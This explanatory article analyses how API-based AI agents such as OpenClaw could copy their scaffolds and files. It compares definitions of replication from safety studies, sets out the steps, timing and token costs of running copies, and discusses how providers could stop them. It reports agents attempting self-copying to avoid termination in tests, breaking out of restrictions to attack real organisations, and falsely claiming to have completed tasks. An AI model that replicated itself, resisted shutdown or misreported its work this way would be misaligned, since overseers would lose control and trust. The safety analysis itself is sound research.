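# Replication by AI agents that run on closed models through an API

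## Agents that run on someone else's model

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a multi-step task, such as fixing software or answering a company's mail, with little or no human direction. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the scaffold turns that text into actions by running commands, opening files and calling the model again.

Many agents use a closed model. The developer keeps the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) on servers it controls and sells access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. The agent's scaffold and files are on a laptop or a rented server, while its model runs on the machines of a provider, the company that serves the model and bills for it. The provider may be the developer or a cloud platform that has the developer's permission.

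Replication means making working copies. A computer virus copies all of its code, but an API-based agent can copy only the part of itself that is on its own machine, and the copy works only as long as someone keeps running the model for it. How much the copies cost, how far they could spread and who could stop them all depend on this relationship between customer and supplier.

### One request from start to finish

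OpenClaw, an open-source agent that drew intense interest from late January 2026, is a convenient example because its parts are simple. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, a few text files, including one named SOUL.md, hold everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest is code that anyone can download.

Suppose such an agent looks after the mailbox of a small shop, and a customer writes to ask where her order is. Her message starts the scaffold. The scaffold opens the file of standing instructions, then the memory (the files that hold the agent's history, plans and notes), then a list of tools for reading mail, searching the order table and sending replies. It combines all this with the customer's message into one long text, the prompt, which it sends to the provider's API. It also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies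 the account making the request.

The provider's server looks up the key and checks that the account is active and has credit, either prepaid money or a spending allowance. If the check fails, the server returns an error and the agent stops. Its files are intact, but it has no model to produce its next decision. If the check succeeds, the server splits the prompt into tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word), runs them through the model on the provider's processors, and generates a reply one token at a time. The provider charges the account for the tokens in both the prompt and the reply.

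The API returns text, which in this case might be a line requesting a search of the order table under the customer's name. The model only writes the request. The scaffold recognises its format, runs the search on its own machine, adds the result to the record so far, and sends the longer record to the API for the next step. Even a question about a parcel can take several such rounds. The model usually carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to resend everything relevant each time, and the provider charges the account for it again.

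The same model may be answering thousands of other customers in the same minute. Everything specific to the shop's agent, including its name, its duties and its record of last week's complaints, is in the text that the scaffold sends. Anyone who has the text and the scaffold can therefore run a copy of the agent somewhere else, if the model is still available there.

The agent's machine holds the scaffold, the instructions, the memory, the key and any passwords for other services. The weights, the processors that run them and the account records stay with the provider. The key is a string on the agent's disk and can be copied like any other text, but it is useful only while the provider's records link it to an account. Two agents with the same key draw on the same balance, so copying the agent may double the spending without adding any money.

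### Why the weights stay behind

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of very small models that build their own successors, points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. The weights shape every word of the output, but the model cannot access them as data. An agent with console access to the disk that holds the weights can still copy the weight file like any other file and start a new instance, without the model processing the file's contents.

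Whether an agent can copy its model's weights depends on whether its tools can reach the disk where the weights are stored. An API-based agent's tools can't, because its commands run on its own machine, which has no weight file, and the provider sends back only the text of replies. A more capable model would not change this, at least as long as the agent uses the service in the ordinary way.

An agent might also steal the weights of the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes this as hard for current models, partly because weight files are very large and partly because some commercial laboratories have begun to introduce safeguards against theft. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, is cited in Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian retelling of a TechCrunch story, as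 saying that unauthorised self-copying may be more likely in an environment that people have already set up to run powerful models. An agent working inside an AI company already has the necessary servers and software around it, unlike a customer's agent on a laptop.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* discusses the mathematician John von Neumann's analysis of self-reproducing machines. In that analysis, a machine of this kind needs a description of itself, which it uses both as instructions for building its offspring and as data to copy into the offspring. An API-based agent's text files fit this role fairly well, since the agent copies them unchanged to the new machine, where they serve as instructions again. But von Neumann's scheme also rebuilds the machinery that reads the description in every generation, whereas an API-based agent does not copy its model. Parent and offspring send their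 files to the same model on the same provider's servers, and that model is the only component that neither could replace from its own disk.

### Two ways of making a second agent

*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a deliberately harmless example. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself at DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her DigitalOcean login to create a server, installs the public OpenClaw code there, copies over SOUL.md and the other personality files, and starts the new instance. There are now two BobClaws with the same character and the same apparent aims. The post's term for this is personality self-replication. "Scaffold copying" is a plainer term that also covers agents without a personality file.

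The illustration doesn't explain how the second BobClaw gets access to its model. Presumably Alice's API key is copied along with the files, and her account then pays for two agents. The free options in the post's later discussion of money are hosting services, such as Oracle Cloud's free tier. These would give a copy a place to run, but they wouldn't by themselves cover a closed model's per-token charges, which may well be the larger bill for an agent that has to call the model at every step.

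Replication is harder to start when the weights must be copied too. A person or agent must first obtain the weights, then move a file that for a large model is about a terabyte (an OpenClaw agent's text files total about 50 kilobytes), then find processors with enough memory to run the model. Once it is running, however, no supplier can refuse it service. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider small models that spread with their weights across household devices such as television boxes. They expect such a replicator to be slow, doubling over days, and hard to shut down, because it has no central point that anyone could switch off.

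Scaffold copying requires almost nothing at the start, but the copies need a model supplier for as long as they run. If a thousand copies all call one closed model, the company that provides the model can cut them all off from it. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists withdrawal of the model as one of several ways to stop such agents, along with action by the firms that host them, action against their funds, and the use of security flaws in their software. It calls withdrawal a partial remedy because an agent can switch to another model and another provider. That is a fair objection, but an agent that switches to another company's closed model still depends on a supplier. The dependence ends only when the agent runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own machine, and it then needs the hardware that weight copying needs.

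The post ranks scaffold copying as much less dangerous than the theft of weights, because a model able to steal and run its own weights would be advanced enough for an AI takeover to be a real risk. It compares scaffold copies to computer viruses, which keep wasting money and time and damaging trust but don't endanger civilisation. Its author nevertheless expects scaffold copies sooner, because making one takes much less skill. The ranking looks reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but it depends on the model behind the scaffold, and a copied scaffold improves whenever the provider puts a better model behind the same API.

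### Where the idea came from

Researchers had discussed self-copying AI for some time under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Zhou and Freeman describe as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. In 2023, researchers who used the term mostly meant a model copying its weights. One proposal that year for a danger threshold discussed agents in detail, including how they might acquire resources and hide, but it still treated replication as copying the model.

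*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, notes that past versions of both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that call for safeguards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, still defines self-replication in terms of copying weights: an agent deploys a complete working replica by copying its model weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines. Under that definition, an agent that runs on a closed model through an API cannot replicate, and BobClaw's night at DigitalOcean would not count. A developer that tested only for this kind of replication could truthfully report none, even if copies of an agent were multiplying on accounts that were paying the developer.

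In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills that replication would require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 lists four groups of these skills: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. An agent on a closed model does not need to obtain weights, and the scaffold case entered the literature through a variant of the threat that RepliBench labels "API only".

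*Personality Self-Replicators* then set the case out at length. The post was prompted less by OpenClaw itself than by Moltbunker, a project whose makers promised agents a way to deploy and replicate across a decentralised network without gatekeepers. The author thought Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent was plausible within a year. On 25 March 2026 the author added a note saying that RepliBench was the earliest description of this particular threat that the author had seen, and deserved any credit for conceiving of it. This is one person's reading of the literature, and an earlier source may exist. The post also mentions an Ars Technica article as the closest thing to a previous description that the author had otherwise found.

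By November 2026 the idea had reached defence policy. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian article based on Euronews reporting, describes a study by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hayum warns of "sovereign agents" that pursue their own survival, obtain computing power, replicate across networks and resist attempts to stop them. One of his examples is Conway, a platform from February 2026 whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could earn enough to support itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents could do rather little at that time, but says they have advanced considerably since.

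### Copying on instruction and copying unprompted

Agents do copy software and set up new instances when a test tells them to. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's simplified replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025, though the Institute still judged real-world success unlikely. Reports of later tests can be misread as showing that a model copied its own weights. Albeu reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed Palisade's self-copying task in 81% of attempts. Claude is a closed model, so it cannot have installed its own weights on the target machine. Anthropic tested replication across a network of eight cloud machines that emulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the large model that did the work ran on a separate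 server and installed a much smaller one on each target.

The UK AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. This statement carries weight because the Institute had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems, but the newest of them dated from October 2025. The Institute also describes a search of transcripts from over 2,700 test runs, but it looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test), not replication.

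Later sources complicate the finding but do not overturn it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports that advanced agents have attempted to copy themselves or their weights in controlled evaluations, and that specific features of the situation typically trigger the behaviour. The February technical report gives an example of such a feature. Its test places the agent among services that an automated process keeps scaling down to reclaim resources, so copying becomes one way to avoid termination. An attempt under those conditions is neither fully instructed nor fully spontaneous. For fully spontaneous attempts, the Palisade paper cites the Institute's finding, so it is not independent evidence.

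Digi24 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed incidents in summer 2026 in which agents in cybersecurity evaluations got past their restrictions and attacked real organisations. Hayum classes these as "persistent" agents, which overstepped in pursuit of a task, and reserves "sovereign" for agents that would replicate in order to survive. The distinction holds on the public accounts, which describe break-ins and not lasting copies. But the incidents weaken any inference from 2025 to the present, because agents that break out of a test to finish a task might also copy themselves to finish one, even without any wish to survive.

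Albeu reports that engineers contained the summer's incidents by switching the models off, and security experts warn that this could fail once copies keep running on other systems. The warning is clearly right for copies that carry the model's weights, but only half right for copies of an API-based agent, because they all stop when the provider stops serving the model. That would also stop every paying customer's agent, so a provider would much rather find and close the accounts behind the copies.

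## What is copied and what counts as a copy

A provider must decide which running programs count as copies of an agent before it can find and close the accounts behind them. With ordinary software, two identical files are two copies. Copies of an API-based agent are harder to identify because the model stays on the provider's servers and the files that are copied begin to change as soon as the copy starts work.

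### The files that set one agent apart

OpenClaw keeps an agent's own files in a folder called the workspace, and the project's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists them. SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. AGENTS.md contains its operating instructions, including how it should use its memory. Smaller files record its name and its user's preferences. MEMORY.md is an edited long-term memory of facts and decisions, and a separate folder holds a dated log file for each day.

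For the shop's mail agent, SOUL.md might contain an instruction to be patient with angry customers, and AGENTS.md might contain a rule against refunds above £50 without the owner's approval. MEMORY.md might include a note that one courier is always late, and yesterday's log might show that a customer is still waiting for her parcel. All of this is plain text that the owner can read and edit.

The scaffold pastes most of this text into the prompt on every turn. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, as it stood in May 2026, the main exception is the daily logs, which the model normally sees only when it searches for them, though the scaffold may add recent ones at the start of a new session. By default the scaffold cuts each file at 12,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, but the rest stays on disk, where the model can look it up. OpenClaw advises loading MEMORY.md only in the agent's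 main private session, so the agent works without it in a group chat.

*OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, gives a slightly different sequence. In that sequence, the scaffold supplies AGENTS.md and some notes on tools, and the agent's first action is to follow an instruction in AGENTS.md to read SOUL.md and its memory files. The two accounts may describe different versions, but in both the model receives the agent's character as text.

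The 50 kilobytes that make an OpenClaw agent unique are very roughly 8,000 English words. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a size of about 119 gigabytes for the weight file in Palisade's May 2026 experiment, more than two million times as much.

The workspace doesn't contain everything the agent needs, because OpenClaw stores settings, credentials and past conversations in a different directory. OpenClaw also advises users to keep secrets out of workspace backups. Someone who copies only the workspace therefore gets the agent's character and memory, but not its API key or conversation transcripts.

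### BobClaw and the Fudan conditions

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could copy themselves. They counted a copy as successful if it had the same functions as the original, was still running afterwards, was separate from the original, and was made entirely without human help. Their agents used open-weight models, so each agent consisted of two programs on one machine: the scaffold and a server that ran the weights. When told to replicate itself, the agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one using Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten.

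In *Personality Self-Replicators*, an agent called BobClaw sets up a second instance of itself on a rented server for its owner Alice, without copying a model. The new instance has the same character and instructions, and with a working key it can call the same model. Whether it can also answer Alice's mail depends on whether her passwords were copied too, and the example mentions only the personality files. The Fudan failures show that something can look like a copy but lack a working model. In some of the Llama trials, the agent did not recognise that a copy needs a running model. It kept trying to get an answer from a scaffold that had no model, or it started a dummy server in the model's place. A second BobClaw without a valid key would similarly have a scaffold but no model it could call.

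*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. It also explained that equal function matters because a copy with all the original's functions could go on to replicate itself. The new BobClaw would meet that standard only if it could also rent a server, so Alice's DigitalOcean login would presumably have to be on the new machine too.

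BobClaw meets the second condition, at least at first, because the new instance keeps running on the rented server after Alice's computer is off. But the condition doesn't specify how long a copy must last. Pan and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the copy was running and answering queries at the end. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes the harder test of whether an agent of this kind can keep itself running for, say, a week. That would begin to measure whether a copy can keep its server and model access, which a check at the end of a two-hour trial cannot do.

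Alice gave the order and went to sleep. Her order doesn't disqualify BobClaw, since the Fudan researchers also told their agents to replicate. Her accounts are a more serious form of help, because BobClaw used a DigitalOcean account for which she had already signed up, arranged payment and passed whatever checks the company makes. The Fudan researchers also provided the machines, so by their standard BobClaw did the copying without human help. A stricter standard would count Alice's setup as the difficult part of the replication.

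### Separate from the original, dependent on the supplier

The remaining condition, separateness, is the hardest to apply to an API-based agent. In their 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues define it as the copy not depending on the original staying alive. Suppose both BobClaws use Alice's key. If she deletes either one, the other keeps running, so the second BobClaw meets this definition.

If the provider revokes the key, however, both agents fail at their next request. If the copy had its own key on Alice's account, it would keep working after the first key was revoked, but not after the account was closed. If it had its own account, it would keep working in both cases, but it would still stop if the provider withdrew the model. Whether two agents are independent therefore depends on which of these events is being considered.

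*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with agents running on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many computers. Each agent belonged to a "deployment", a set of instances that Kubernetes manages together, and an automatic process kept shrinking that deployment. The agent could add instances to its deployment or create a new one outside it. An agent using Qwen2.5-72B made new instances in eight of ten trials but never completed an escape to a new deployment, so the process could still remove its additions. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in seven of ten. Extra copies on a single API key resemble Qwen's additions, because somebody else can remove them all with one action. Even Claude's escaped instances still depended on Anthropic's API.

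Pan and colleagues left closed models out of their tests because of this dependence. They argued that if OpenAI shut down the server for its o1 model, an agent using o1 and its replica would both stop working. This argument requires more independence than their condition does, since the replica depends on the company that supplies both agents, not on the original agent. Their main test in 2024 also allowed a shared dependence, because the original and the copy ran on the same machine and switching it off would have stopped both.

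The researchers could reply that they used a single isolated machine as a safety precaution, after earlier runs across two devices, and that a model is part of an agent in a way that electricity is not. That is reasonable, but the disagreement is then about what counts as part of the agent. If the provider's server does, BobClaw copied only a portion of itself, whereas if the server is part of the agent's surroundings, like the rented machine and the network, BobClaw made a complete copy that needs particular surroundings to run. Alice wants to know whether deleting the first BobClaw will end the matter, so she needs to know whether the copy is separate from the original. Someone asking whether anybody could stop the copies needs to know about the model's provider.

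### Definitions that require the weights

Other researchers include the weights in their definition of a copy. In one task used by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an agent must deploy copies of itself across a network of machines. Making a copy means serving a set of model weights and running an agent script, and the test then checks whether the copy can do the same task. An agent that reaches its model only through an API has no weights of its own to serve, so it cannot make a copy in this sense. RepliBench, the wider set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has an "API only" variant that allows for such an agent.

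Zhang and colleagues also make the weights part of their definition, but their tests include GPT-4o and several Claude models, whose weights the agents could not have copied. According to an appendix, a replica of a closed-model agent copies only the agent system and its configuration, and continues to reach its model through the API. The results list these replicas alongside full ones. Under the paper's definition, Claude Sonnet 4's replication rate of 100% in both scenarios would mean that it had copied its weights twenty times, but none of its replicas included them.

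The paper defends counting API-based agents as replicas. It argues that twenty of them take up scheduling capacity, network bandwidth and request limits, fill the logs and add ways for the system to fail, and that an agent that creates ten escaped deployments has evaded oversight whether or not the weights are local. This is persuasive for whoever runs the machines, although the hardware differs greatly, since each open-weight agent in the experiments had four large graphics processors and each closed-model agent had none. The argument is weaker when applied to control, because the provider could stop all twenty API-based replicas without touching the cluster.

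In Palisade's tests, by contrast, weights were transferred, but they belonged to another model. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the researchers asked the GPT and Claude agents to install Alibaba's Qwen on the target machines. The runs show that the agents can set up a working model on a machine they have broken into, but not that they can produce another agent with the same abilities, as the first Fudan condition requires.

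### Sub-agents, restarts and backups

OpenClaw can also start sub-agents for research or other slow jobs. Each has its own context, uses its own tokens, and reports its result to the agent that requested it. In the May 2026 version, OpenClaw gave a sub-agent AGENTS.md and the tool notes but not SOUL.md or MEMORY.md. According to the documentation on OpenClaw sub-agents, a sub-agent also lacks the tools for managing sessions by default. BobClaw's sub-agent would therefore have BobClaw's working instructions but not its character or memories. It would fail the Fudan conditions on function and, in normal use, on lasting beyond its task.

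A restarted session is easier to mistake for a copy because both begin in almost the same way. When Alice tells BobClaw to begin a new conversation, the old exchange drops out of the prompt and the scaffold builds a new prompt from the files. The second BobClaw at DigitalOcean also began this way. After a restart, there is still one agent with one set of files, whereas the DigitalOcean instance has its own set, which can change independently of the first.

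A backup has the files but isn't running. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private Git repository (Git is a tool that records versions of files). Its instructions for moving an agent to a new computer are to fetch that repository, point the settings at it and start the program. BobClaw took nearly the same steps. Following these instructions moves Alice's agent if she switches off the old machine, and otherwise leaves her with two agents. Backups also make deleting a running agent less effective, because anyone with the files and a valid key can start it again, without whatever it wrote after the last save.

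A stranger who opens a chat with the same closed model gets no part of BobClaw, even if the same processors handle both conversations. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing* page similarly treats an agent as a set of workspace files, login profiles, model settings and stored sessions. A single installation can run several such agents, which are still different agents even if they share a machine, a program and a model.

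### How copies drift apart

BobClaw and its copy start with the same personality files, which stay identical until one of the agents writes to its own. Suppose the shop's agent copies itself on Monday night, and on Tuesday a customer complains to the original that a refund went to an old bank card. The original resolves the complaint and adds a line to MEMORY.md about checking card details. The scaffold includes that line in the original's later prompts, so on Wednesday it checks a card that the copy would have accepted. Unless someone links the two folders, neither agent has access to what the other has learned, and if both have the mailbox password, they may answer the same customer twice.

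An agent's character can drift as well as its facts, because an OpenClaw agent can edit any of its own files, including SOUL.md. Bau Lab describes a newly installed agent as generic and says that after a week it has its own email account, browser, social media presence and opinions. Two of the lab's agents, Ash and Quinn, use the same model, Kimi K2.5. According to descriptions written by the agents or the people who work with them, Ash manages a chat server for experiments on how agents interact, while Quinn summarises AI news and prefers watching to speaking. This example shows how different two agents can be on the same weights, but it does not show how far copies drift, because nothing suggests that Ash and Quinn began as copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats changes in an agent's character as mutations on which selection could act.

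If the memory files aren't copied, the copy keeps the original's manner and rules but loses what the original has learned, including some practical skills. The shop's second agent would still be patient and ask before making a large refund, but it would have no record of the unreliable courier or the customer waiting for her parcel. When Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured a mail program, then wrote down the procedure so that they could follow it after a reboot. A copy without those notes would have to work out the procedure again. Even a copy with them might have to reinstall the program, because it is software on the old machine and not part of the text.

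An agent can also produce a new agent that is not a copy of itself. Flux, another of the lab's agents, began in a conversation with Ash instead of being set up by a person. It has a different character from Ash and does different work, making generative art and preparing daily briefings. Someone estimating how fast agents multiply would probably count Flux, but someone searching for Ash's files would not find it.

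### What the agent is

Most of these borderline cases depend on what someone takes the agent to be. Readers of *Personality Self-Replicators* argued about this with its author, who also discussed *The Artificial Self*, a work on AI identity. They distinguished four things that "the agent" could mean, and the author agreed that each could correspond to something that replicates.

The first is the model's weights. If BobClaw is the weights, then all that happened at DigitalOcean is that the same agent received requests from one more address. Oddly, this account also implies that a provider replicates the agent whenever it loads the weights onto extra servers to meet demand.

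The agent could instead be a conversation instance, meaning the model together with the accumulated context of one particular chat. BobClaw would then end whenever Alice started a new session. Copying it would require the transcript, which OpenClaw stores outside the workspace.

A persona, or character, is a stable pattern of behaviour that results from the prompt and the model's training. One reader pointed out that Claude shows a fairly limited range of characters regardless of the prompt, so SOUL.md can hold only part of BobClaw's persona. A persona can also exist without a file. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, a forum post from April 2026, the experimenters had a persona direct its own transfer to other models and tested whether it persisted without the original prompt.

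The last candidate is the scaffolded system: the model plus its tools, prompts and memory. The table applies the four accounts to three cases.

| The agent is | BobClaw starts on a second server | A stranger chats with the same model | BobClaw's files start on another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No copy | No copy | No copy; a different agent |
| A conversation instance | A new instance; a copy only if the transcript came too | A new instance, unrelated to BobClaw | A new instance |
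| A persona | A copy | No copy of BobClaw | A copy if the character survives |
| A scaffolded system | A copy of everything except the model, which both share | No copy | An altered copy |

The argument over the post's title was about the last two rows. A reader suggested dropping "personality self-replicators" because OpenClaw agents are scaffolded systems, and because "personality" sounds too much like "persona", which usually involves the weights. The author replied that a scaffolded system includes the model, and that the name was meant to convey that only a handful of identity files has to move, which people kept misunderstanding. The author agreed that the resemblance to "persona" was unfortunate, but said there was a shortage of suitable words. Someone else suggested the name "prompt viruses".

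Both sides have a point, since the author was naming what moves from one machine to another and the critic was naming what runs after the move. "Scaffold copying" avoids the confusion with personas, but it is also flawed, because the scaffold is the part that the new machine can download from a public website without copying it from the old one.

For an agent on a closed model, the scaffolded system is the most useful of the four accounts. It fits how OpenClaw separates agents, and it includes the shared model, which is easy to overlook under the persona account. But it makes BobClaw's identity depend partly on a component that neither BobClaw nor Alice controls. If the provider replaces the model behind the API with a newer version, both BobClaws become partly different agents, even though no file on either machine has changed.

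## The steps, time and cost of making and running a copy

An agent that copies its own scaffold has to take six steps, as BobClaw did one night at DigitalOcean. It has to obtain a host (the machine the copy will run on), install the scaffold there, transfer its files, supply an API key with credit, start the new agent and confirm that it works.

### From an empty server to a working agent

The table gives rough figures for an OpenClaw agent whose owner already has an account with a hosting company. Few timings have been published, so most of the times are estimates.

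| Step | Time | Money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a host | 1 to 2 minutes | Nothing, or about $5 a month | Estimates |
| Install the scaffold | 2 to 10 minutes | Only the tokens the original agent uses | Estimate |
| Transfer the files | About a second | Nothing | Calculated from file size |
| Supply a key with credit | Seconds if inherited; minutes to days if new | Whatever credit the account needs | Estimate |
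| Start the agent | Under a minute | Nothing | Estimate |
| Confirm that it works | Under a minute | About 5 cents | Time estimated; cost calculated from published prices |

*Personality Self-Replicators* lists Hugging Face's Spaces and Render among the free hosts that should be good enough for such an agent. The post's estimate of the file transfer time is deliberately cautious, assuming a full megabyte of text, including the agent's history and to-do lists, and a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second. At that speed, a megabyte (eight megabits) uploads in 0.8 seconds, and the 50 kilobytes of core files would take about 0.04 seconds.

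Bau Lab already combines several of the steps into a single command. It uses a small tool named clawnboard to set up both the agent and the machine it runs on, which is rented from the hosting company Fly.io.

An agent can easily skip confirming that the copy works. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its April 2025 *RepliBench* post that models in its replication tests sometimes claimed to have completed a task without taking any action. The simplest check is to send the new agent a message and wait for a sensible reply, which shows that the host, scaffold, key and credit all work.

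The time needed to make a working copy depends almost entirely on how the copy gets its API key. If it inherits the original agent's key, the key is transferred like any other file, and the whole job takes roughly five to fifteen minutes. Creating a new key on an existing account adds a minute or two, provided the agent can log in. Opening a new account requires at least some contact details and a way to pay. If the provider also checks identity, a person may have to review the application, which could take days or end in refusal.

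### A formula for the running cost

Over a time T, a copy costs

C(T) = S + T(h + p_in·n_in + p_out·n_out)

Here S is the one-off cost of setting up the copy, and h is the hourly rent for the host. The prices of one input token and one output token are p_in and p_out, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens the copy sends and receives per hour. T is in hours.

Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on 13 November 2026, and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Anthropic also offers to run customers' agents on its own machines, and charges $0.08 for each hour an agent is working. The small server, at an estimated $5 a month, costs less than a cent an hour.

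A copy with nothing to do still uses tokens, because OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals to look for new work, a feature called the heartbeat. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) gives the default interval as 30 minutes. Suppose that at each wake-up the copy sends 20,000 tokens, gets 500 back, and finds nothing that needs attention. The input figure is reasonable for an agent with full files and little conversation. OpenClaw limits the agent's own files to 60,000 characters, which is about 15,000 tokens by the rule of thumb of four characters per token in its *Token use and costs*. Descriptions of tools and skills take up some of the rest.

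A copy that wakes twice an hour uses 40,000 input tokens (n_in) and 1,000 output tokens (n_out) an hour. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the input costs 8 cents an hour and the output 1 cent, for a total of $2.16 a day, or about $65 a month. The server adds about 17 cents a day.

This figure is probably low for an agent that people also talk to. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that the heartbeat runs in the same session as ordinary conversation, so each wake-up resends whatever conversation has built up. A wake-up that finds work needs several calls. Tools cost money even when the agent doesn't use them. The standard description of Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 tokens to every request, or 63 cents a day for this copy. By default OpenClaw shows neither the wake-ups nor the replies that report nothing to do, so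 Alice could forget about the second BobClaw until she sees her bill.

A busy copy costs far more to run than an idle one. Suppose it uses Opus 5.5 and makes 200 calls an hour, each with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Every hour it sends 10 million tokens, which cost $40, and receives 200,000, which cost $4. The total is $44 an hour, or $1,056 a day, and the rent is negligible by comparison. With $100 of credit, the idle copy could run for 46 days and the busy one for 2 hours and 16 minutes.

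Most of the set-up cost S is also for tokens, because the original agent has to call its model for each command it runs on the new machine. Each call resends the record so far, so the calls get longer. If the first prompt has b tokens and every call adds d more, the agent sends kb + d·k(k−1)/2 tokens over k calls. If the job takes 30 calls, starting from 20,000 tokens and adding 2,000 each time, the agent sends 1.47 million tokens, more than half of them because of the growing record. With 500 tokens of output per call, S is about $3.10 at Sonnet 5.5's prices. The number of calls is a guess, but S would still be small if the true number were three or four times higher. Running the busy copy for about four minutes also costs $3.10.

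### How prompt caching changes the figures

Most of what an agent sends is text it has sent before. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed form of the beginning of a prompt for a while and charges much less for that text when the next request begins with it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading stored text costs a twentieth of the normal price on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and a tenth on most of its older models.

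The five-minute cache raises the idle copy's daily bill from $2.16 to $2.64, because it expires long before the next wake-up. The copy pays the higher storage price 48 times a day and never reads the stored text. The one-hour cache works much better, because Anthropic renews the stored text whenever a request reads it. A copy that wakes every 30 minutes can keep its prompt stored indefinitely after paying about 8 cents to store it once. If 19,000 of the 20,000 tokens repeat and the other 1,000 are new each time, the daily cost falls to 43 cents. OpenClaw likewise recommends that its users set a wake-up every 55 minutes for a one-hour cache.

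The busy copy calls so often that the five-minute cache never expires. If 48,000 of its 50,000 tokens repeat from one call to the next, an hour costs $1.92 for reading stored text, $2.00 for storing new text and $4.00 for output, a total of $7.92 instead of $44. A real agent would cost somewhat more, perhaps a dollar or two an hour, because a record that grows by 2,000 tokens a call soon exceeds 50,000. The agent has to replace its history with a summary every so often, and the provider then has to process and store the new text. Caching also cuts the cost of setting up a copy from $3.10 to about 50 cents.

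The table repeats both examples on four of Anthropic's models, leaving out rent, the first storage charge and the cost of summaries.

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Idle copy, per day | Idle copy with caching | Busy copy, per hour | Busy copy with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.11 | $0.03 | $1.10 | $0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2.16 | $0.43 | $22.00 | $3.96 |
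| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $4.32 | $0.85 | $44.00 | $7.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $8.64 | $1.53 | $88.00 | $13.92 |

The choice of model affects the cost more than caching does. Caching cuts these bills to between a sixth and a quarter of their original size, while the most expensive model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest before caching. On Haiku 5.5, a thousand idle copies would use about $26 worth of tokens a day. Their servers, at $5 a month each, would cost over six times that, unless several copies shared a machine. However, Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple work such as sorting and extracting text, and it might not manage the harder parts of an agent's job. Its price also rises fivefold for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

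Newer models are also cheaper. Bau Lab says one of its agents, Doug, runs on Claude Opus 4, which still costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Without caching, the busy copy would cost $165 an hour on that model, nearly four times as much as on Opus 5.5.

### How many tokens real agents use

Both examples depend on assumed token counts, and the published figures for real work vary enormously. In an example from Anthropic's price list, an hour of coding on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 58 cents, including the hosting charge. The busy copy sends 50,000 input tokens in a single call.

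Measurements suggest that the higher figure, 10.2 million tokens an hour for a busy copy, is closer to the truth for programming. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so its average must have been above 1.5 million. At that rate, the busy copy's hourly tokens would cover fewer than seven problems, which is a heavy but believable workload for an agent that programs without a break. An agent that answers a shop's mail would presumably need far fewer tokens.

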